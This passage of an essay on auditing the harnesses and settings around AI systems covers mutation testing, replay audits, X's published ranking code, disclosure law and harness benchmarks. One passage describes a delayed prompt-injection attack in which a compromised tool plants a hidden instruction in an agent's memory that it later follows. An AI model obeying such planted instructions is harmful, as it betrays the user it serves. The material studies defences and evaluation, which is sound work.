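Engineers use mutation testing to check how good a set of tests is. They plant small mistakes in a copy of the program and run the tests again. A mistake that makes a test fail is "killed", and one that doesn't "survives". If the threshold is tested only at 0.68 and 0.72, changing it to 0.69 or 0.71 survives. So does replacing the 0 in line C with a 1, unless some test includes an unreadable reply. Joshi used this method to check his own tests. For example, he cut a retry limit from four to three, and this change was killed. He treats any change that survives as a sign of a missing scenario.

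Researchers have used mutation testing on AI for years. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes earlier work that altered training data, training programs and trained neural networks. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) moves closer to orchestration code by altering only one stage of a system that screens an agent's tool calls for malicious instructions. It replaces that stage's verdicts with a constant yes, a constant no, random verdicts or shuffled ones. If the altered system and the original perform the same on a benchmark, one possible explanation is that the stage hardly affects the final output. At SF Express, this test would have revealed the AI model that never received a case, because no change to its answers could have changed a decision.

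Tests should cover harmless cases as carefully as harmful ones. Joshi describes a change that hid files containing passwords from his agent. The change passed a security review that measured only what it blocked. The same kind of review, applied to ordinary work, showed that some projects could no longer read their own settings. He now recommends running a fixed set of everyday tasks after every security change.

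### Replaying past cases

Mutation testing shows whether the tests fail when a setting changes. To learn whether people would notice, an auditor can change one setting and compute what the program would have done in logged cases. The flip rate is the share of those cases with a different outcome.

The table gives invented results for one day of the screening service, with 9,000 messages in the majority language and 1,000 in the minority language. The program originally held 400 of them.

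| Change | Newly held | Newly delivered | Flip rate, all messages | Majority language | Minority language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Mean to maximum | 900 | 0 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 15% |
| Mean to majority vote | 60 | 50 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Missing score from 0 to the average of the others | 7 | 0 | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Timeout from 30 to 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

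Changing the default for a missing score flips only seven outcomes, but six of them are in the minority language, whose speakers are more than 50 times as likely to be affected. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would probably have concluded that the default hardly matters.

The majority vote shows why totals are a poor substitute for flip rates. It would change the outcome for 110 messages, but the number on hold would rise only from 400 to 410.

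#### Labeling the flipped cases

A flip rate measures how often decisions change, but not whether the changes are good or bad. Reviewers can find out by labeling only the messages that flipped, because the two rules treat all the others alike. For the majority vote, they would need to read only the 110 messages whose outcome would change.

| | Newly held | Newly delivered | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
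| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 10 more on hold |
| Harmless, majority language | 33 | 41 | 8 fewer on hold |
| Harmless, minority language | 12 | 4 | 8 more on hold |

Overall, the vote would stop ten more harmful messages a day without delaying any more harmless ones. However, a breakdown by language shows that eight delays a day would move from a group with 9,000 messages to a group with 1,000. Whether stopping ten more threats and scams a day justifies this shift is a value judgment, and the replay puts it in terms a manager can understand.

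The auditor should not act on a single day's results, though. If the change had no effect on harmless messages in the minority language, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8% of the time. Replaying a month of messages would show whether the change had an effect.

#### What the log has to contain

An auditor can replay only what the service recorded. If the log keeps only the average, a message at 0.57 might have had scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, or scores of 0.9 and 0.8 plus a default of 0 for a judge that never replied. A different default would change the outcome only in the second case, and the auditor couldn't tell from the log which case occurred.

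*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If a log omits a field that a rule depends on, no number of other entries can show whether the system complied. The paper also reports that logs often leave out retries, fallbacks and approvals. For example, a log may show that an agent sent an email with a manager's approval but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. An auditor then can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the check. Joshi's harness displayed 43 errors in about three weeks of one person's use without recording their types.

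Better logs need not slow a system down much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action in advance and writing a record that reveals tampering added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Privacy is a more serious objection for a service that carries personal messages. The company could delete the messages after a month but keep the scores for a year, so it could still replay past cases with a different threshold or averaging method.

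Some changes can only be tested with new runs. If the log contains response times, it can show what a shorter timeout of 20 seconds would have done. It can't do the same for a longer timeout of 60 seconds, because it lacks replies that might have arrived after the program stopped waiting. To test the longer timeout, the auditor has to send the stored messages to the judges again. A judge may not give the same score twice, so the auditor should first repeat the run with nothing changed. If 0.5% of outcomes flip in that run, a flip rate of 0.6% with the new timeout is little evidence that the timeout had an effect.

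### Changing settings together

Changing settings one at a time can hide how much each one matters. Suppose the auditor considers lowering the threshold and also changing line M so that it delivers the flagged messages reviewers have no time for. The table shows how many outcomes would differ from the current program's on an ordinary day.

| | Unreviewed messages stay on hold | Unreviewed messages go through |
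|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.70 | 0 (current settings) | 200 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 100 | 200 |

One change alone flips 100 messages, and the other alone flips 200. Together they flip only 200, because the 100 extra messages go to the end of the queue and come straight out again. If the company had already changed line M, an auditor testing the threshold would find no flips and might drop it from the list, even though it is the most important number in the program.

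The opposite can also happen. In Tempe, the limit on braking could have cancelled out the benefit of removing Uber's one-second delay, and removing only the limit would have allowed just 0.2 seconds of braking. An audit that tested each change separately could have concluded that neither the delay nor the limit was a problem.

With three possible values for each of the 13 settings, there are 3^13, or about 1.6 million, combinations. Trying each change on its own takes 26 replays, and trying every pair of changes takes another 312. That is feasible when a replay only repeats some arithmetic on stored scores. When each run means paying for 30,000 new calls to the judges, testers can use a design that covers many pairs per run, so that 15 runs include every pair of values from different settings at least once. These runs can still miss problems that appear only with a particular combination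 of three settings.

### A 30-item checklist

Joshi's check of his own harness, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what a systematic audit can find in a working system. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 did not and 5 were untested. His rules allow a builder to answer yes to an item only if a test supports that answer.

Several of the failures were in what the harness reported to the user. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds, the harness reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but it ran to the end in all three runs. In another test, a command with a three-second limit kept running after the harness had reported a timeout. This matters to someone who presses Stop to prevent a deletion, because the deletion may still go ahead.

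The count of 14 depends on a strict scoring rule, under which a single counterexample fails an item. The failures rest on 12 separate observations, and four of them would have scored better on a narrower reading of the checklist. Joshi wrote the checklist, the scoring rule and the harness, and he alone scored the results. He might have been lenient with his own work, but he also based the checklist on problems he had met in this harness, so it was likely to expose the harness's weak points. We therefore can't infer from this result how other harnesses would do. The result does show that a builder who knows a system well and has written more than 1,000 test files for it can still find basic guarantees that it fails to meet.

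The checklist is less helpful with value judgments. It includes a check that a spending cap stops the agent, but not whether the cap is so low that people with complicated problems get no answer. A company could pass all 30 items even if every threshold were badly set.

### The written case and what reopens it

Audit results are easier to challenge when presented as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It states a claim, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence. Here is a short assurance case for the screening service.

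| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In each language, the service stops at least 80% of threats and scams, and no harmless message waits more than 24 hours |
| Conditions | At most 5,000 messages a day, with all three judges available |
| Evidence | Boundary tests, a month of replays, a labeled sample of delivered messages, and counts of unreadable replies |
| Known weakness | The sample contains few harmful messages in the minority language |
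| Reopen if | Anyone changes a listed setting, prompt or flag; a judge gets a new version; volume passes 5,000; or unreadable replies pass 1% in either language |

The service carries 10,000 messages on an ordinary day, so writing this down shows that the conditions don't hold before anyone looks at the evidence. The company can't honestly sign the case as it stands. It could hire reviewers, weaken its promise to senders or deliver some flagged messages unread.

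People who write a safety case, the argument that a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that supports it. After a fire on an RAF Nimrod aircraft killed 14 people in 2006, a public inquiry found that the plane's safety case had missed key dangers, partly because many of those involved already assumed the plane was safe. A company can reduce the risk of missing dangers this way by paying someone else to look for flaws in the argument.

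The last row of the table matters because systems change after an audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for continuously monitoring deployed systems and estimating the risk that they break a stated limit, since users, data and infrastructure all change. A better model can also make old settings harmful. Joshi suggests that when the model changes, builders should list every rule, such as a forced retry, that they added to make up for a weaker model, and remove those that no longer help.

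Most teams would get little done if they reopened the whole case for every edit, so they can use the flip rate to sort changes. The screening company might let programmers approve a change that flips less than 0.1% of outcomes in every group and send any other change to the setting's owner. The new default for missing scores would go to the owner because it flips 0.6% of outcomes in the minority language, though only 0.07% overall. The 0.1% limit is also a value judgment, so the programmers shouldn't set it.

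### What tests can't settle, and who should

Replay assumes that people would have behaved the same way under a different setting. If the service had held messages at 0.60, scammers would have noticed that fewer victims replied, and some would have reworded their messages. Honest senders might have called instead or left the service. The log also contains replies to messages that a stricter program would never have delivered. A replay is therefore most reliable for the first few days after a change, and the company should compare the replay's predictions with what has happened a month later. A trial on some users would capture their reactions, but it would also expose them to whichever setting turns out to be worse.

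Testing has a more basic limit because it only compares a program with its specification. If the programmer who misread Colorado's rule on cancer patients had also written the test for it, the program would have passed. Citron proposes that independent policy experts write the test cases, including unusual ones, and that agencies run them before launch and whenever the policy changes. She also considers keeping the cases secret so that contractors can't build a system just to pass them. She argues that the law must require this kind of testing, because a contractor who wants to submit the lowest bid will leave it out.

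Independent experts can catch a departure from the law, but they can't work out the right threshold if the law doesn't specify one. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly conclude from the COMPAS dispute that someone has to choose a definition of fairness before an auditor can apply it.

That person should answer for the harms in both columns of the hazard table. A head of fraud prevention hears about scams and a head of customer service hears about delays, so neither should decide alone. The people affected should also have a say. For public benefits, Citron suggests review boards that let the public comment on a system's design and testing. She cites Denver's welfare reform board, whose members included business representatives, service providers and welfare recipients. A private company has no such duty to its users, but it could let a panel that includes speakers of the minority language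 choose between the mean and the majority vote.

Companies will also be tempted to let AI do more of the judging. In an experiment reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in shopping chatbots. With help from AI agents, they tried a wider range of attacks, and their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The human auditors had the final say on what counted as a failure, but they often accepted the AI's assessment with few changes. The screening company could therefore use AI to find the 110 flipped messages and draft the table, but its panel should read a sample of the messages and discuss them before seeing what the AI recommends.

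## Who can see the code, and what the law requires to be disclosed

To replay a month of messages, an auditor needs the program, its live configuration and its logs. Most users of the screening service have none of these. The table shows what each of five people could see and which of the 13 settings they could find.

| | What they can see | Settings they could find |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether their own messages arrive | The hold with no time limit (line M), and roughly where the threshold lies for messages they test |
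| Outside researcher with published code | The program, without its live configuration or logs | The averaging and the retry loop, but not the threshold if the program reads it from a configuration file |
| Auditor the company hires | Whatever the contract covers | All 13, or none if the contract covers only the judge models |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | All 13, if its staff know what to ask for |
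| Internal reviewer | Everything, including the people who wrote the code | All 13, and sometimes the reasons behind them |

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that tests from the outside can show how a system behaves but not why. A user who receives a scam, for example, can't tell whether the judges scored it too low or one of them failed and counted as 0. The first problem calls for better judges or a lower threshold, and the second for a different default. Outside researchers rarely get beyond such tests. Of the 176 algorithm audits in a 2025 review that Bekavac and Mayer cite, only one inspected source code directly.

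The people with the most access to the code tend to be the least independent. An internal reviewer works for the company, and a hired auditor may want the next contract. A regulator has neither conflict of interest, but its staff may not think to ask what happens when a judge model fails.

### What X published, and when

The social network X, formerly Twitter, offers the best evidence of what outsiders can learn from published code. To fill a user's For You feed, a model predicts how likely that user is to like, reply to or report each post. The code around the model multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

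```
score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + ... + w_report × P(report)
```

X has published several versions of this code, which differ most in how they treat the weights.

| Release | Weights | Some of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | In a readme file that describes the software | The trained model, data and key parameters |
| September 2025 | 30 weights, all set to 0.0 | Live values, and the prompts for X's language model, Grok |
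| January 2026 | None | The trained model, its training data and the advertising code |
| May 2026 | Names only | The file that defines them |
| August 2026 | Published | Some prompts and cutoffs, and the full production model |

In 2023 the readme for Twitter's open-source algorithm gave a like 0.5 points and a reply 13.5. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, doubted that outsiders could learn much from the release without the model's features, parameters and data. The weights could also go out of date quickly, since platforms change them often and X had already updated the file once, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

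X's January 2026 release was a rewritten program that disclosed less about the weights. According to PPC Land (2026), it listed 15 predicted actions and showed that blocks, mutes and reports count against a post, but it didn't give the values of the weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X said it had left them out "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave a pretense of transparency and that nobody could use it for an audit.

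In May, X released code that referred to more than 60 constants by name, including `FAVORITE_WEIGHT` and `REPORT_WEIGHT`. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the file defining them was missing. Outsiders could at least tell from the names which numbers to ask for.

### What the missing numbers decide

Two hypothetical posts show why the numbers matter. A user has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.4% chance of replying to it. For a provocative remark, the chances are 10% for a like and 1% for a reply.

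| Weights | Holiday photo | Provocative remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.154 | 0.185 |
| August 2026: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| September 2025 code as published: both 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remark ranks first if a reply counts more than about 17 times as much as a like. Someone with only the January or May code could see that the program rewards both actions, but not which of these posts it would rank first. Published defaults can be just as uninformative, because with every weight at 0.0, all posts would tie.

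Bekavac and Mayer studied the September 2025 version, which has roughly 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, then sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider gets | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| II | The logic, with values set elsewhere | The 30 ranking weights |
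| III | Only the call to an outside service or model | Grok's labels for spam and violence |
| IV | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra ways to reach users |

They found 13 places where code that the feed uses depends on something X had not released. The parts that decide which posts appear, and in what order, were mostly in classes III and IV. Even the visible numbers could be misleading. For example, the code multiplies a reply's score by 0.75, and by another 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the reply's author, which leaves 56% of the original score, but both multipliers are defaults that X can override in the live system.

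Old code can also mislead auditors. X had left parts of its 2023 program in the repository, and these referred to 36 parameters that no longer had definitions. An auditor who didn't check whether the current feed still used this code could have reported that X was keeping 36 parameters secret, when they belonged to a system X had stopped running.

Some choices had also moved out of the code. In 2023 the program multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, and outsiders could read those numbers and object to them. By 2025 those boosts were gone or no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input. The 2025 code doesn't show whether the trained model favors paying accounts, or by how much. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*,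 made a similar criticism of the January release, arguing that biases no longer appear in the source code because the model has learned them from what gets attention.

### The August release

On August 13, 2026, X published the weights it assigns to user actions. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report.

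Many people divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. The weights multiply the probabilities that one particular viewer will act, and the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. On average, then, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. As with Facebook's reaction weights, outsiders needed to know the typical values of the inputs as well as the weights to understand the formula.

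The release also let outsiders find settings they might never have thought to ask about. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) examined the code that detects coordinated spam in replies and found limits that X's announcement hadn't mentioned. The code doesn't run if the author of the original post has fewer than 1,000 followers, and it skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials.

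The follower threshold meets the working test for a value judgment. Spam under a small account's posts reaches few people, so the threshold is defensible, but it leaves small accounts without this protection. An outsider found the threshold in a day because X had published both the rule and the number.

X still withheld the prompts that define coordinated spam for a language model, "to reduce gameability". An anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing*, adds that X replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99 and left out the advertising auction. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July that third-party reviewers would check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

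Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that users who had posted at least ten times in a month would also be able to download a summary of the labels on their account and posts. Users can learn from this summary that X limited a post's visibility, which they can't learn from the weights alone.

X has kept changing the weights. Mick, who tracks each release with the help of Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore became weaker relative to a like. At equal probabilities, one "not interested" counted as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December. Mick also found that one switch was missing from the public code, so he could not confirm whether a new rule against posts that fish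 for replies was active.

### What the law asks for

European and American rules differ in what they ask companies to disclose, and few of them reach a retry rule.

| | Threshold | Aggregation rule | Retry rule | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Only if it is a main parameter | The main criteria and why some count more, but not exact weights | Hardly ever | The public |
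| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Yes, if it is a key design choice | Yes, with its rationale | Only if it is a key design choice | Authorities |
| EU data protection law | Its effect on the person's result | How the person's data led to the result | Only if it affected the result | The person, and a court or authority if there are trade secrets |
| US guidance on model risk | If the bank treats it as part of a model | If the bank treats it as part of a model | Unlikely | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisors |

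#### Recommender systems

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. X could probably comply by explaining why it values a reply more than a like, without revealing that it gives a reply ten times the weight. Onyx Digital Intelligence concludes that the Act's transparency rules don't require platforms to publish prompts, model weights or source code.

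Code may not contain those reasons. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes an August 2026 post on X by Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. He wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, so it had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts. A reader who saw only the new number would not have known what problem it was meant to solve.

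Other articles give some people more information. Under Article 17, a platform that demotes a user's post must give the user a statement of reasons. Article 40(3) lets regulators require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems, which could cover every setting in the table. Article 40(4) gives approved researchers access to data that isn't public. It doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that it doesn't exclude code. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors the data they need.

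The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the Act, involving the design of the paid checkmark, X's database of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None concerned how X ranks posts, though the Commission extended a separate investigation in January 2026 to cover the risks of X's recommender system, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence.

#### High-risk AI systems

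The EU AI Act requires more detail, but only about systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, that documentation must cover, among other things, the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimizes for, and how its software components fit together.

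For a program that approves loans, the documentation required by Annex IV should cover the threshold and the rule that combines several scores. This comes close to the traceability that aviation engineers practice, except that Annex IV doesn't require a reason for every setting. A programmer who allowed three retries and entered a 0 when all three failed probably wouldn't consider that a key design choice, even if it led the program to reject applicants whenever a credit bureau's server was down.

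The provider must show the documentation to authorities on request, but not to applicants or the public. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

#### Decisions based on a score

EU data protection law gives rights to the person who receives the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

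The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the law allows only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the person might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender doesn't know and the bureau claims it made no decision. The ruling limits how far a company can follow Jeffrey's advice to report a probability and leave the decision to others, because a company that sells scores can share responsibility for a decision even if its customer chose the threshold.

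In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A company might explain how different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

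An explanation of that kind can reveal a threshold's effect without giving its value. Telling an applicant that €200 more income a month would have secured the loan is more useful than telling them the threshold is 0.70. The same reasoning arguably applies to default values. If the program rejected someone because it entered a 0 after a lookup failed four times, an explanation that mentioned only income and debts would not describe what had happened.

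#### American banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They still expect banks to document their models and have people who didn't build them challenge the assumptions. The new guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank could therefore examine a credit model thoroughly but treat the retry loop around it as ordinary software. Other rules may cover that software, but the reviewers who know most about the model might never see it. The guidance gives customers no right to see anything, although a separate American law gives people who are refused credit the right to know the main reasons.

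### What agent developers disclose

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, companies decide how much to publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each, such as guardrails, evaluations and outside testing. Of the resulting 240 fields, 135 were empty.

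The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A safety report on the underlying model doesn't show when an agent's harness stops it or asks for approval.

Developers may publish an agent's code without publishing full safety information, or the reverse. Seven agents had a published framework or harness. Two of those agents, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, were among the four with no documented way for a user to stop them. A programmer could search the code for a way to do so, but most users couldn't. Claude Code was not among the seven, but it was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

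An empty field means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so the company may still have done the work. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments.

### Secrecy and confidential access

Companies keep settings secret partly because people would exploit them. A scammer, for example, could exploit the screening service's use of 0 for an unreadable reply. Spammers can see from the follower limit X published that this check won't catch them under posts by small accounts. Guides to getting more reach on X now list how many points each action earns. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, though such posts were common long before it published the weights.

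The risk of exploitation is a stronger reason to hide some settings than others. Knowing that a company judges a filter's accuracy by an average over all languages doesn't help anyone evade the filter. Some weaknesses are better fixed than hidden, because a scammer can discover by trial and error that garbled messages get through. X withheld its weights for security reasons in January but published them in August, which suggests that it found at least this risk acceptable.

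The other argument against disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. A credit bureau may have spent years working out which factors predict whether someone will repay a loan, and a competitor could copy its published weights in an afternoon. The argument is less convincing for a retry limit or a default, which would be little use to a competitor.

Neither argument rules out confidential access. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court decided that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs how much the customer should see. Auditors and approved researchers under the Digital Services Act must also follow confidentiality rules. A platform can ask regulators to change a researcher's request if granting it would create serious security problems, but Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that this provision doesn't cover the explanations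 platforms owe their users.

Confidential access still leaves the public relying on the auditor's word, which is a problem if the company chose and paid the auditor. The auditor can reduce this reliance by publishing a setting's effects instead of its value. The screening company's auditor could report that a missed scam counts as three times as bad as a delayed message, and that a failed judge affects speakers of the minority language more than 50 times as often as other users. Users could object to either finding, but scammers wouldn't learn which words to change.

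## The case for and against making orchestration code a primary object of safety review

Getting access to a company's code and reading it takes time that a safety team could spend testing the model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the code causes and whether a quicker review would find the same problems.

### Changing the harness and keeping the model

The most direct evidence for reviewing a harness comes from experiments that change the harness but keep the model the same. HarnessAudit, the benchmark of 210 tasks whose score multiplies completed work by safety adherence, includes a few such comparisons. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for ten combinations of model and harness. They gave teams of agents ordinary jobs, such as processing a refund, without showing them the exact rules about which tools each role could use. A program then checked each run's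 log against those rules.

Three models each ran in two harnesses, the open-source OpenClaw and the one made by the model's own developer. Only these three pairs isolate the effect of the harness.

| Model | Developer's harness | Safety adherence, OpenClaw → developer's | Task completion, OpenClaw → developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
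| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.53 → 0.34 | 0.66 → 0.76 |

GPT-5.4 was safer than Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw but less safe when each model ran in its developer's harness. A company that chose GPT-5.4 because of the OpenClaw results and then used it in Codex would have made the wrong choice.

Running seven models in the same harness, OpenClaw, isolates the effect of the model. Their safety adherence ranged from 0.34 for Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven models will usually be more spread out than two harnesses, so average differences are a fairer comparison than the full range. Two of the seven models picked at random differ by 0.17 on average, while changing the harness moved the score by an average of 0.14, so on this measure the harness mattered almost as much as the model.

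Three pairs with one run per task are weak evidence, though. The scoring also tends to give lower scores to agents that take more actions, because each violation subtracts 0.15 or 0.30 regardless of the run's length. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score in Codex to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions there, so part of the drop may reflect the number of actions rather than less careful behavior. The extra violations still matter to the people whose records the agents opened. Liu and colleagues also conclude that harness design sets the ceiling for safe deployment, but these results can't establish that. The best overall score, 0.41, came from Gemini in OpenClaw, the harness in which both Claude models did worse.

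A second benchmark, *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested attacks that take effect later. For example, a compromised tool returns a hidden instruction, the harness saves it to memory, and the agent follows it in a later session when the user asks for something harmless. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher if the system stops the attack earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex. Scores in Claude Code ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model.

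Codex did well in this test and badly in HarnessAudit. The results don't conflict, since HarnessAudit never ran the same model in Codex and Claude Code, but they suggest that no harness is safest in every respect. The combination with the best total score in HarnessSafe had the worst score, 47.0, for attacks hidden in reusable skills (saved instructions for particular jobs).

A skeptic can accept all these figures and still see no reason to read the code, because both teams found the differences by running the systems. The figures do show that a safety test should use the same harness the model will run in. Reading the code becomes useful afterwards, when someone has to find out whether GPT-5.4's extra violations in Codex come from a permission rule, a step limit or a prompt, and decide which to change.

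### Two settings and a puzzle benchmark

The harness can also change what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special test setup to reach that score. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

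ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups for the previous model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
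| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Without it, the lowest and highest scores were 45 percentage points apart.

Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress in the model. ARC Prize's list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the first score comes from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's higher score to its harness. In the benchmark's own software, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a big improvement on 7.78%, but much smaller than the gap in the list.

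This matters for safety if a company decides which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do. A test in a harness that discards the model's reasoning could make the model look harmless, even though a customer who turns on two settings gets a far more capable system.

Whether the adapter adds any ability is debatable. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers fit a harness to each model's features, whereas ARC Prize deliberately chose a generic one. On that view, the standard harness withholds a kind of memory the model normally has, and the lesson is to test models under realistic conditions rather than to audit code. ARC Prize holds that the two setups measure different things and labels its results accordingly.

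### The 100-line harness

Results from programming tasks suggest that a reviewer might do better to concentrate on the model than on the code around it. mini-SWE-agent has only about 100 lines of code, but its reported results are in the range of those from far larger harnesses. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used it to compare two models, Claude Sonnet solved 85–89% of the tasks and the weaker Claude Haiku solved 44–49%. Changing the feedback that the agents received between attempts made no detectable difference.

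But their test had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of feedback at the size they observed. It also didn't vary the tools. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that did vary them. An automated process started from a harness with only a command line and kept improving it until the harness solved 71.9% of a benchmark's problems. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. Changing the system prompt alone did not help.

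Coding benchmark scores are also weak evidence of safety. The only safety controls in mini-SWE-agent are limits on cost and steps. Codex adds rules about which commands may run, an AI reviewer for approvals, and a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. None of these helps fix bugs, so they don't raise the score on a benchmark that counts fixed bugs.

A small program can also be harmful. The screening service has 16 lines, and 13 of them contain a setting. Its small size is a reason to audit it, since someone can read the whole program in a few minutes.

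### Changes between training runs

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (September 2026), Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that safety reviews happen at the wrong times. By their reading, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already call for testing models in strong harnesses. But the companies mostly reassess a model after events in training, such as a large increase in computing power. A company could rewrite the harness and make the system much more capable without triggering a new assessment.

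The argument starts with an agent that repeatedly revises its own work. Suppose a quality score runs from 0 to 1, and the first draft scores 0.6. Later revisions can add at most 0.4 in total, so if the agent keeps revising indefinitely, its gains must shrink toward zero. With a given set of tools, the limit may be lower, say 0.8, because the agent can't make or check some changes. If it writes a script that lets it test its changes separately and keeps the script for later rounds, the limit might rise to 0.9. Its gains could then grow again, even though nobody has retrained the model.

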